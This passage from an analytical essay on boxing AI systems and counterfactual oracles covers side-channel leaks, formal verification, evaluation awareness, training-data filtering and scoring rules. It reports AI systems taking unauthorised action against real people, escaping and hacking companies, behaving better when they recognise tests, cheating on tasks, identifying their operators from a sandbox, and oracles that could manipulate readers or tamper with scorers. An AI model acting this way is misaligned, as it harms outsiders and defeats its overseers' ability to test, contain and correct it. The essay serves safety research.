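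0.2 × 1,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.0002

and

20 × 3,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.06

Even with the higher figure, the chance of no fault is about 94%. The theorem run is much smaller, with a thousand processors working for ten hours. That is 10,000 device-hours, or at most 0.0002 expected faults.

The estimate may be too low because studies of memory often count each memory chip as a device, and one processor can use dozens of them. With 50 chips per processor, the range for GPT-3 becomes 0.01 to 3, and the highest figure for the theorem run becomes 0.01.

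*DRAM Errors in the Wild*, a study of memory in a large fleet of servers, gives a far higher rate of 25,000 to 70,000 errors per billion device-hours for every megabit of memory. Much of the gap may come from the difference between errors and faults, which *Understanding Memory Failures on a Petascale Arm System* (Ferreira, Levy and colleagues, 2022) explains. A fault is an underlying defect, such as a stuck bit, and an error is a wrong value that results from it. Ferreira and colleagues counted about 4.37 million errors in roughly eight months on Astra, a supercomputer with 2,592 nodes at Sandia National Laboratories. One fault caused more than 91,000 of them, though most faults caused only one error.

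The memory detected and corrected all of those errors, so the programs never received a wrong value. Only undetected errors could give a confined system any information, and Ferreira and colleagues left these out of their study. Davidad's figure therefore roughly indicates how often memory errors occur, but it doesn't measure how often a well-built machine would pass an error to a program.

The system could also learn very little from an undetected error. Davidad describes the changed bits as about as random as they come, and sees no way for a program to extract facts about life on Earth from them. On Astra, higher temperatures were not strongly associated with more errors, so a program could not reliably infer even the temperature from them. Davidad wants error correction mainly for reliability, because in the worst case a single changed bit could reverse the sign of a system's goal.

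Noosphere89 (2022), in *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, went further and put the probability of a useful inward leak at zero. The argument relies on a "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that nobody can learn from completely random data. This applies to errors caused by cosmic rays, but a flaw in a chip can produce errors with a pattern, which is what worried β-redex. Davidad drew a narrower and more plausible conclusion, and would bet heavily that a task-specific AI could not learn any virology through side channels if its laboratory made a decent effort at determinism.

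### Signals that leave the box

Determinism does much less to stop outward leaks. A running computer draws power, gives off heat and emits faint radio waves, and all of these can vary with the calculation. People outside may use any physical instrument to detect them, and davidad notes that such signals are very difficult to suppress completely. Distance is the best defence, but it doesn't hide when an answer arrives, which can also carry information. In the theorem run, the operators therefore collect the file at the end of the run, whether the proof took one minute or nine hours.

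A faint signal leads to a breakout only if something outside responds to it in a way that helps the system. Unless this happens by chance, the system needs information about which signal to send. A prover with no information about its surroundings has no basis for choosing one, so preventing inward leaks also makes outward leaks less dangerous. This protection fails if the system already has information about how computers work and what kind of people run them.

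Shutdown at the end of a run can't prevent a breakout during it, so isolation alone has to contain the system for the entire run. Isolation has failed in practice. The EU may soon investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped and hacked other companies, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A shorter run gives the system less time to find a weakness, but also less time to find the proof.

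### Could operators check the system in advance?

Operators might want to prove before the run that the program will do no harm. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) shows that no method can do this for every program. The proof builds on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem. Turing proved that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

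Now suppose that someone had a perfect harm-checker. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program that does two things:

1. It runs T on I, in isolation.
2. If T stops, it does something that harms people.

The new program causes harm if and only if T stops, so a perfect harm-checker would let us determine whether any given T stops. Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every T, so a perfect harm-checker cannot exist.

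To apply the theorem to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the system can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. They acknowledge that people can still predict what many particular programs will do, and that an imperfect checker might have a very small error rate. Engineers can already prove things about restricted kinds of program, but they think this cannot help with a superintelligence. In their view, a system needs powerful sensors and information about the whole world to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change, whereas the theorem run uses neither.

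In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge points out that developers need to understand one particular program, not every possible one. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Developers could also build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. CSER adds that even a program that is predictable in principle can have consequences nobody foresees.

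A fixed limit on the number of steps removes the impossibility. One can find out whether T stops within a million steps by running it for up to a million steps. The same test shows whether the program in the proof reaches its harmful instruction within the limit. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, therefore propose that developers build AI systems that always stop.

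The checking may still be hopelessly slow. Their earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), explains that a guarantee for every input of L bits may require 2ᴸ tests. For inputs of 600 bits, the size of the compressed theorem, that is about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ tests. The one-question design needs a guarantee for only one input, so one test would be enough. But that test would mean running the system on the theorem, and the operators wanted to know whether that was safe before doing it. The authors also warn that a program that always stops can become part of a larger system that doesn't, if something keeps restarting it. People who respond to an empty folder by starting another run would create such a loop.

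The test also requires a definition of harm that a computer can apply. A program can check whether a file contains a valid proof, but it cannot check what people will do after reading it.

In any case, a box blocks every program alike, so nobody has to predict which ones are harmful. By contrast, Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. The same reply applies to *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (2026), which uses Turing's result and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. A sound box can contain a program even if its behavior is unpredictable.

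### What engineers can prove about the box

The strongest evidence that a software barrier is sound comes from formal verification. Engineers prove mathematically that a program meets an exact specification, which can show that a certain kind of bug is absent, while testing can only reveal bugs that are present. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that decides which other programs may use which parts of the machine). *It's Time For Secure Operating Systems* (Heiser, 2025) describes seL4 as the first kernel with a proof of correctness, from 2009, and as the most comprehensively verified.

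The proofs depend on assumptions about the hardware, and Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney research group that works on seL4, says such proofs "can never be absolute". According to the group, the proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in its mathematical model of the machine. It covers information that one program leaves in the kernel's storage for another to find, but not information that leaks through timing, as when one program slows another down.

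Work on preventing timing leaks was still under way in 2025 and 2026. Trustworthy Systems states on its project page, *Time Protection*, that no current general-purpose operating system can prevent them. The group has designed and built mechanisms to do so in seL4, but has not finished proving that they work. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, worked on one part of the proof, which concerns the memory the kernel uses. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains that the effort relies entirely on a new hardware-software contract, a precise statement of what the processor must guarantee. The proof does not apply to a chip that breaks this contract. Sison also describes a long-standing gap between the kernel's specification and what developers of verified programs would need to build on it.

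People interested in AI containment have started to use similar methods. LessWrong's topic page *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists a "formal confinement prototype" that the user Quinn posted in November 2025.

The unfinished work on timing matters less for the theorem run than for an ordinary server. Timing leaks between programs arise when they compete for the same hardware, and the prover has the machine to itself. If the operators put nothing else on it, the prover has no other programs' secrets to learn. The size of the system is a bigger obstacle. A very capable AI would probably need many GPUs, connections between them, and software to control them. A proof about the kernel does not show that any of these work correctly.

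## Systems trained on human text

Even a flawless box and a neutral question don't remove what the system learned before the run began. Developers build a language model by training a program to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Predicting the next line of a quarrel or a sales pitch takes some understanding of what the people in it want, so the program learns that too. The same text describes computers, network security, AI companies and the people who work at them. It probably also includes forum posts about boxing AI, and perhaps even the protocol that the operators are following.

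Operators can't hide the existence of humans from a system trained on human text, so it only has to infer from the theorem which familiar situation it is in. A bare Lean file could come from a training exercise, a published benchmark, a mathematician's work or the sealed run. Lean's shared library of definitions changes constantly, so a system that knows the library's history could probably date the file from the names in it.

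### Telling a test from real use

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, is the best-studied case of a model working out its situation from a prompt. It affects whether operators could check an oracle before relying on it, since a system that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, of which 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. After each record, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the exchange seemed meant to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance. The record's score is the share of questions to which the model answered "test":

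P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

Here K is the number of questions, and each v is 1 for "test" and 0 for "real use". The researchers then calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen record of real use, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, where scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic's Claude, from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI's GPT and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google's Gemini. In an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025), the best result was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on records in which a model carried out a task with tools.

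Some of this apparent skill reflects writing style. Li and colleagues found that the model that produced the record accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores for real-use records, and that every model tended to classify Claude's records as real use. They treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice without prompting. That assumes the models answer honestly, which neither they nor earlier researchers tested.

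An AUROC of 0.89 is also far from certainty. Suppose a model flags 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations, and one conversation in a hundred is a test. Among 10,000 conversations, it would flag 80 tests and 1,980 real conversations, so only about 4% of its flags would be right. The same arithmetic could help the operators of the theorem run. If the sealed run looks just like a million earlier practice runs, the prover would have little basis for identifying it as the one that counts. But a theorem that nobody has proved might still stand out from the practice theorems.

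Noticing a test unprompted is harder than identifying one when asked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studied this after Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against real people during a security test in July 2026. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges that actually tested whether the models would stay within their instructions. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified the purpose 45% of the time.

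Newer Claude models recognised the test much more often, unprompted and when asked, and broke the rules less. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models were better behaved or just better at spotting tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation. Operators who rehearsed the theorem run with a language model would face the same problem, since the model might behave well only because it knew it was in a rehearsal.

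A model's chain of thought may not show whether it has recognized a test, because a model can represent information internally without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to a model's internal activity, separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models examined.

Models also misjudge their situation. During the July incident, Mythos 5 described a real software developer as part of the simulation. In later reconstructions, it often concluded that the developer was an AI because the developer's project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A human who uses such assistants would have the same file, so it isn't evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument like this one. All of them favoured the view that the developer was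 simulated, which would have made it acceptable to carry on.

This counts against the hope that an oracle would be safer if it believed nothing existed outside its box. A system that thinks no real person is affected has one less reason for restraint. But the belief may not have made much difference in this case, because Mythos 5 continued in the reconstructions even when its notes repeatedly indicated the developer was real.

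*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes research by Nayan and colleagues which found that recognising a test and acting on it are abilities that vary independently. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its results. But telling it what the evaluation measured made a substantial difference, and a false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

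A small experiment in November 2026 suggests that this is changing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line at the top describing it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work "very tentative", since it took a couple of days and tried a single change to the prompt. The added line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

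These percentages describe models from 2025 and 2026 and will soon be out of date. The trend is more relevant to a superintelligent oracle. Newer models are better at recognising evaluations in every commercial family that Li and colleagues tested. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of their US rivals within months. Operators should assume that a far more capable language model would recognise any rehearsal that differs visibly from the real run.

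### Guessing who wrote a text

Language models can infer facts about an author that the author never states. Staab and colleagues (2024) tested this on 520 real Reddit profiles labelled by hand with eight personal attributes. *SPARC* (2026), which reviews this work, explains that the models did not need to have memorised anything about the authors. The profiles were too sensitive to publish, so other researchers created a substitute called SynthPAI, in which language models play 300 invented people and write more than 7,800 comments.

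Researchers used that collection in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) to find out what a model retains about an author. Some language models carry forward a recurrent state, a large block of numbers that summarises what they have read so far. The researchers had a model called Qwen process an author's comments, then took 8,192 numbers from its recurrent state, less than 0.2% of the total. A second program estimated the author's age from those numbers alone. Its estimates were off by 6.56 years on average, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the median age, and were closer for 216 of the 300 authors.

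Both experiments used far more revealing material than a theorem. The invented authors wrote about 26 comments each, and a language model playing a 60-year-old may make that age more obvious than a real 60-year-old would. A formal statement contains no slang or memories of school, but it may be easier to attribute than it looks. Files in Lean's public library name their authors at the top, so a system trained on that library has labelled samples of how particular people write formal mathematics.

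A computer's surroundings can reveal more than the text does. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent running in a sandbox on its research platform had, despite the institute's initial countermeasures, identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. That agent could explore its surroundings, whereas the prover in the theorem run should find nothing except one file. Still, the result shows why inward leaks matter more when the system has read human text. A language model might work out which laboratory it was in from a folder name that would be meaningless to a program that knows only Go.

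### Working out what the training text leaves out

Developers who want to keep a language model ignorant of certain facts could delete them from its training text. This works only if the remaining text does not imply those facts.

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on a small, specialised set of examples. In one of their five tasks, the examples gave only the distances between well-known cities and an unnamed city identified by a code number. After training, the model could identify the city as Paris and answer questions that depended on this, without writing out any reasoning. In some cases, fine-tuning worked when putting the same kind of examples in a prompt did not. GPT-4 performed better than the older GPT-3.5.

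Later experiments came closer to the situation of a boxed system. Betley and colleagues (2025) showed that models can describe the behaviour their training examples teach. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, after training on descriptions of made-up chatbots but no samples of their writing, correctly named at least one of the chatbots when shown sample replies. It had connected something new in the prompt with a fact from its training that the prompt did not mention. A language model would need to make the same kind of connection to recognise the theorem run from an old forum post.

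The puzzles were simple, and the researchers chose examples that pointed to one hidden fact. The success rates are for the models of the time. A more capable system could find longer chains of inference through the remaining text, but no system can recover a fact the text has no bearing on.

### Filtering out a subject

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. The filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. It was also much harder to teach them the subject through further training than it was with models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. But the filtered models could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt, so filtering does not protect against a question that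 supplies the missing facts.

AISI reached a more cautious conclusion in October 2026 about models that work with proteins. It found that filtering was effective and selective but might not last if someone fine-tunes the model later. This matters less in the theorem run, because nobody trains the system further once it is in the box.

Removing information about humanity from training data would be much harder than removing virology. Biological threats take up a tiny part of the web, while nearly all of it was written by people, mostly about people. Developers could more realistically remove everything about AI and computer security. But if ten million documents mention AI companies and a filter catches 99.9% of them, 10,000 remain. A model might not learn a laboratory skill from a few stray documents, but one is enough for it to learn that AI companies exist. It might also infer this from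 articles about electricity demand or chip prices.

### Text that stops at a given date

Another approach is to train a model only on old text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1913. The Ranke-4B project produced models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, each trained on 80 billion tokens, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes similar work on Polish text from before 1918. Developers have to train such models from scratch because a modern model fine-tuned on old books has no real cutoff, as *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper about a model of classical Chinese, points out.

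Modern knowledge can easily get into the training text, for example through a recent introduction to an old novel. Luo and colleagues filtered their collection extensively by date and tested the model on 2,344 historical events, to check how well it covered its own period and whether it had any information from later. They also used only vocabulary from historical documents in the examples that taught it to follow instructions.

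Training only on text from before 1913 makes a model less capable. Luo and colleagues describe TypewriterLM's performance on language understanding only as "reasonable". Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 280 times as many as TypewriterLM. Developers can't easily close that gap, because a limited amount of writing survives from before 1913.

A 1913 cutoff removes electronic computers and AI research from the training text but leaves plenty of material on how people persuade and deceive one another, including novels, sermons, election speeches and reports of fraud trials. It also leaves Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), in which a society has destroyed its machines because it feared they would one day dominate people. The operators would also have to teach the model Lean, a programming language, which would be a strong hint that the year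 is no longer 1913.

Date-limited training could also show how much missing knowledge a very capable system can reconstruct. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he offers this as a test of human-level general intelligence rather than a safety measure. But if a system passed, that would be strong evidence that developers can't hide a conclusion by deleting it from the training text while leaving its premises in.

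Those premises were unusually good in 1911. Physicists already had special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces and an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, which is far more than three pictures of a falling apple. A system might fail the test only because it had too little text to learn from, and passing would not show that it could work out who was running it. Evidence from 1911 bears on the laws of gravity because those laws do not change over time, but nothing written then determines which companies would build AI a century later or what their staff would be like.

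### Provers and players without human text

The most thorough way to keep an AI ignorant is to train it without any human writing, as with AlphaZero, which learned by playing games against itself. It became stronger than any person at Go, chess and shogi, but it can only play those games.

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, is closer to the theorem run. Its developers generated random geometric diagrams, used a program to work out what followed from each, and trained a language model from scratch on about 100 million of the resulting theorems and proofs. The system solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People chose the notation and the rules of geometry, but the theorems came from random diagrams, so the training data was close to a neutral input. A million theorems made this way would contain far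 less information about human interests than a million that mathematicians had picked.

The system handled only plane geometry, expressed in a special-purpose language. For algebra and number theory, Google DeepMind built a second, broader prover, AlphaProof, which relied on the kind of human material the geometry system had avoided. AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model and practised on problems that people had written and another language model had translated into Lean.

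Neither system shows whether a superintelligent prover could do without human text. Random generation produces mostly dull theorems, and the definitions that make a theorem worth proving tend to come from people. If such a prover is possible, it would come closest to the ignorance that the one-question design requires. Operators who choose a language model instead should assume that it knows what kind of people they are, and make sure that it cannot use this knowledge during the run or benefit from it afterwards.

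## Shutting the system down before anyone reads the answer

A system that knows its readers well can still be harmless if it gains nothing by influencing them. The operators of the theorem run try to ensure this by shutting the system down before anyone reads its answer, so that it no longer exists when a reader might do something for it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, found that shutting the system down before anyone reads its answer removes its motive to manipulate readers, but also its motive to give them a good answer. Much of their paper is about restoring the motive to answer well without bringing back the motive to manipulate.

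### A model with one dangerous answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the box is perfect and the system is arbitrarily intelligent. A person has just asked it a question, and it chooses one output from the list

o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e

An episode runs from the question to the point where the system's reward is settled. The ordinary outputs o₁ to oₙ end the episode. The output e is a message that eventually leads people to release the system, and release brings the highest possible reward, so a system that maximises its reward will choose e.

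Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, rather than show, that such a message (e) exists. They do so because a design that is safe when e is available will also be safe when it isn't.

Now suppose the operators switch the system off as soon as it has written its output, and read the output afterwards. The episode ends with a reward of 0 whatever the system wrote. The system therefore gains nothing by choosing e, but it also has no reason to prefer a correct answer to gibberish. It might still write e by accident, but this is very unlikely if dangerous messages are a tiny fraction of all possible texts.

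This difficulty is easy to avoid in the theorem run. A proof-checking program can grade the file before the power goes off, so that the reward depends only on the proof. Forecasts are harder because nobody can grade a forecast of a company's profit until the profit is known, and by then the people who read the forecast may have changed the profit.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle is meant for questions of this kind. In a small, random share of runs, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call erasure events, no person reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to how accurate the answer was. In every other run, the reward is 0, and people read the answer only after the operators shut the oracle down.

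Let F be the quantity in question, o the oracle's forecast and E the erasure event. The indicator I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where S is a proper scoring rule, a way of scoring forecasts under which reporting one's true expectation earns the most on average. A common choice is −(F − o)², which penalises the square of the error. Suppose a profit will be either 4 or 8, with equal probability. A forecast of 6 is wrong by 2 either way and scores −4. A forecast of 8 scores 0 half the time and −16 the other half, for a worse average of −8. In general,

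average score = −(variance of F) − (mean of F − o)²

If the forecast cannot affect F, the oracle can change only the last term, and it does best by setting o equal to the mean.

The best forecast for a counterfactual oracle follows in three steps:

1. Runs outside E pay 0 for every forecast, so only the average score within E matters.
2. Within E nobody reads o, so o cannot change F. In symbols, E(F | E, o) = E(F | E), where E( ) with brackets means an expected value.
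3. Since S is a proper scoring rule, the best forecast is o = E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

The message e now has no special value, because the reward is already 0 in any run where people read it. The system can earn a reward only in runs where nobody reads the message, and in those runs e is just a bad forecast.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) reaches the same result with a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. No arrow leads from the state of the world to the reward when people read the answer, or from the answer to the world when the system can earn a reward. So whenever the system has an incentive to influence the world through its answer, it can't. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the actual world beside a second one in which nobody reads the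 answer, and bases the reward only on the second.

The system must not be able to predict which kind of run it is in. If it could predict that people would read its answer, it could also predict a reward of 0 whatever it wrote, and it would have no reason to be accurate. The operators can prevent this by having a separate device make the random choice after the system has written its answer.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

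Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the design with companies whose profits depend partly on the oracle's forecasts. If people read the forecast, a company's profit becomes

70% of what it would otherwise have been + 60% of the forecast

Take a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast. The counterfactual oracle says 6. Once investors and customers read this, the profit rises to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast is too low. A forecast of 7.8 would also be too low, because it would raise the profit to 8.88. The forecast x that comes true after publication satisfies

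x = 4.2 + 0.6x

which gives x = 10.5. An oracle that earned its reward for the accuracy of published forecasts would do best to say 10.5, and the company would then earn 75% more than it would have without a forecast.

A forecast is self-fulfilling if issuing it makes it true in this way, and self-defeating if issuing it makes it false. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) defines a correct public forecast as one that matches what happens when somebody issues it. The counterfactual oracle's forecast of 6 does not meet that definition because it is self-defeating, although the company would have little reason to complain about the result.

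Self-fulfilling forecasts are more worrying when any of several forecasts would come true if made. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* gives the example of a respected system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence, and the company fails. If a forecast of survival would also have come true, the system has effectively chosen the company's fate. A system that optimizes for accurate forecasts may even favor bankruptcy, because a failed company's share price is easier to predict than a healthy one's.

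To test their design, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, these profits ranged from 0 to 25. The network learned only from erasure events, and its error fell to zero in those events but not on published forecasts. Even a network that has learned the unpublished profits perfectly will be wrong by 30% of a company's unpublished profit whenever people read the forecast. If every company comes up equally often, the average squared error on published forecasts is about 19, or a typical error of about 4.4.

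The experiment shows that the algebra works in a simple program. But the network could output only a number, and the researchers had fixed in advance how people would respond to it, so the result doesn't show that the design would restrain a manipulative system.

Real people do respond to forecasts. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026), 201 people played five rounds of a game with two boxes. Box A always held $1. Players were told that an AI had predicted their choice, and that box B held $3 if it had predicted they would take box B alone, but nothing if it had predicted they would take both. Each player actually faced the same fixed prediction in every round, yet the share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. The increase came mainly from players who were always predicted to take both boxes. They kept finding box B empty, and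 more of them began to take both. This may reflect ordinary learning about money more than faith in AI, but a company's investors also respond to how a forecast affects their prospects.

### Ordinary training on random questions

The network in the company experiment learned by comparing its outputs with the correct answers, which is ordinary supervised learning. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argues that the whole design is best understood this way. An erasure event is a run that the operators use for training, and the rule against reading the answer prevents the system from influencing the correct answer used to train it.

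One reason to keep training a forecaster, rather than stop after past data, is that the world changes and old lessons go out of date. Another is that a system might behave well on the training questions and badly on the real ones. If any question can become a training question, and that choice is made only after the system answers, the system cannot treat the two kinds differently. Wei Dai quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls this a formal guarantee.

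The guarantee is weaker for rare failures. Suppose that 1% of runs are erasure events and that the system gives a manipulative answer to one question in ten thousand. On average, people would read 99 manipulative answers before one fell in an erasure event. Even then, the scorer would record only a bad forecast. The correction would come too late if one such answer is enough to cause a disaster.

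Learning is also slow, since at that rate the system needs about 50,000 questions to get 500 lessons. Critics also say that a reward of 0 in the other 99% of runs might teach the system that its actions make no difference. The operators can avoid this by not training on those runs.

A system that answers one question and is never used again cannot learn from that run. It must have the right motive before the run starts, which depends on whether training produces systems that care only about the current episode.

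### What the operators have to get right

The argument holds only if the system cannot manipulate its scorer. In an erasure event, a physical device takes the true figure from some source and compares it with the forecast, so a system that could corrupt the device or the source would be rewarded for doing so. In a comment on Wei Dai's post, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected that making the scorer hard to hack raises the same problems as boxing, because "you're still running a system that is looking for ways to hurt you."

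Wei Dai replied that the scorer could be extremely simple, since it only has to keep the forecast in memory, receive the true figure from elsewhere and subtract one from the other. That gives a system much less to attack than a human judge does. This seems right, but Wei Dai then found a deeper problem. A system whose goal is an accurate forecast behaves exactly like one whose goal is a small reported error, until it gets a chance to tamper with the scorer. Even the system with the first goal could improve its score by escaping and changing the true figure to match its forecast. The operators need a system that ignores any influence it has over that figure, which Wei Dai considered a rather unnatural kind of system for training to produce.

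Someone must also be able to score the answer without reading it. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if, in an erasure event, people still test the treatment and the scorer receives the result. Designs are much harder to score than forecasts. Testing a recipe for a new drug requires making the drug, so a recipe that nobody reads would still affect the world through the automated laboratory that follows it.

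After an erasure event, people must not put the same question to another oracle. Suppose the first oracle expects people to ask a second oracle and read its forecast of 6. The profit will then be 7.8 even though nobody reads the first oracle's answer, so the first oracle's best forecast becomes 7.8. If the second oracle expects people to ask a third, its forecast changes too, and the error passes back along the chain. Avoiding this takes discipline, because a government that asked whether a dam would fail might have to accept that the answer was gone and that it could not ask again.

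Finally, the box has to contain the system until shutdown. The reward rule makes the message e worthless to the system, but it could still gain from a breakout. If it got out during the run, it could take over the scorer or bring about the outcome it had forecast. Since it doesn't know whether the run is an erasure event, it has some reason to try this in every run. In an erasure event, the score may arrive months after the operators switch the machine off, which would give anything the system left running elsewhere time to affect the score.

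### Several oracles and hostile futures

Two companies can undermine each other's counterfactual oracles even if both are careful. A commenter on Wei Dai's post pointed out that when one oracle's answer is erased, people can still read the other's, so each oracle learns from outcomes the other has influenced.

The profit example shows how badly this can go. Suppose both oracles predict the profit of the company that would earn 6, each with its own 1% chance of an erasure event. When the first oracle is being scored, people have almost always read the second oracle's forecast, and the reverse is also true. If the two oracles settle on the same forecast x, it satisfies

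x = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6x) + 0.01 × 6

so x is about 10.4, almost exactly the self-fulfilling forecast that the design was supposed to avoid. Neither oracle has tried to manipulate anyone. If the companies shared one random draw, so that both answers were always erased together, both oracles would go back to 6. That would require rival companies to coordinate, and to know about each other's oracles in the first place.

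A stranger objection applies to forecasts that reach far into the future. Wei Dai warns that an oracle may predict that a hostile agent, such as an unfriendly government or another AI, will take control of the oracle's reward. Suppose that in the world where nobody reads the forecast, a hostile AI gains control over F before the forecast date. It could then set F to any value, including one whose digits contain a message. An honest oracle would predict those digits and people would read them in the ordinary runs, so an AI that exists only in the imagined world would have influenced the real one.

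For this to happen, the hostile AI would have to appear in time and care about a world other than its own. The oracle would also have to predict the AI's choice exactly, and the answer would have to be long enough to hold something dangerous. A two-digit forecast of next week's profit is therefore a worse target than a long report on the year 2060. People could accidentally extend the reach of short forecasts by responding to each erasure event with another oracle that looks further ahead. One proposed precaution is to use no oracle for N days after an N-day forecast is erased. But this does not rule out two oracles running at the same time, each of which might help create an AI that would reward the other.

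Asking for a proof of a theorem avoids these difficulties, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on what anyone does later. The same is true of other questions whose answers a program can check immediately. The counterfactual oracle is useful for a wider range of questions, but it has these difficulties as a result.

### Does the forecast describe the wrong world?

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that an oracle answering as if nobody will read its answer is wrong about its readers' situation. Anyone who reads the answer knows that it has not been erased. If the outcome depends on what readers come to believe, the oracle has forecast what would happen if nobody read the answer, rather than what will happen now that someone has.

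The system forecasts a world in which nobody reads its answer, and how much this matters depends on the question. That is the right world to forecast when the question asks for a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that help them prevent what is forecast. Engineers who want to know whether a dam needs repair should ask what will happen if nobody warns them. The same paper proposes a version in which answers are erased only in the world model the system uses for planning. People can then read every real answer, but the operators no longer have real runs with erased answers to check the forecasts against.

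Heitzig's own example is a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and a confident forecast will bring in money and effort. Suppose forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true if announced. The question gives the oracle no grounds for choosing among them, but its choice will help determine the founder's future.

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, which a fixed rule selects. For any set C that people might be told, let f(C) be the probability of success once they act on it. A suitable answer satisfies

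C = { f(C′) : C′ is part of C }

In other words, if readers narrow the answer down and act on any part of it, the result is still in C, and C contains only such results. The oracle reports the smallest such set, so it has no choice about what to answer. If answers must be intervals and people's reactions meet certain conditions, the interval runs from the result without a forecast to the value that repeatedly publishing and correcting the forecast would approach. In the profit example, the forecasts would go 6, 7.8, 8.88, 9.53 and so on towards 10.5, and the oracle would report "6 to 10.5".

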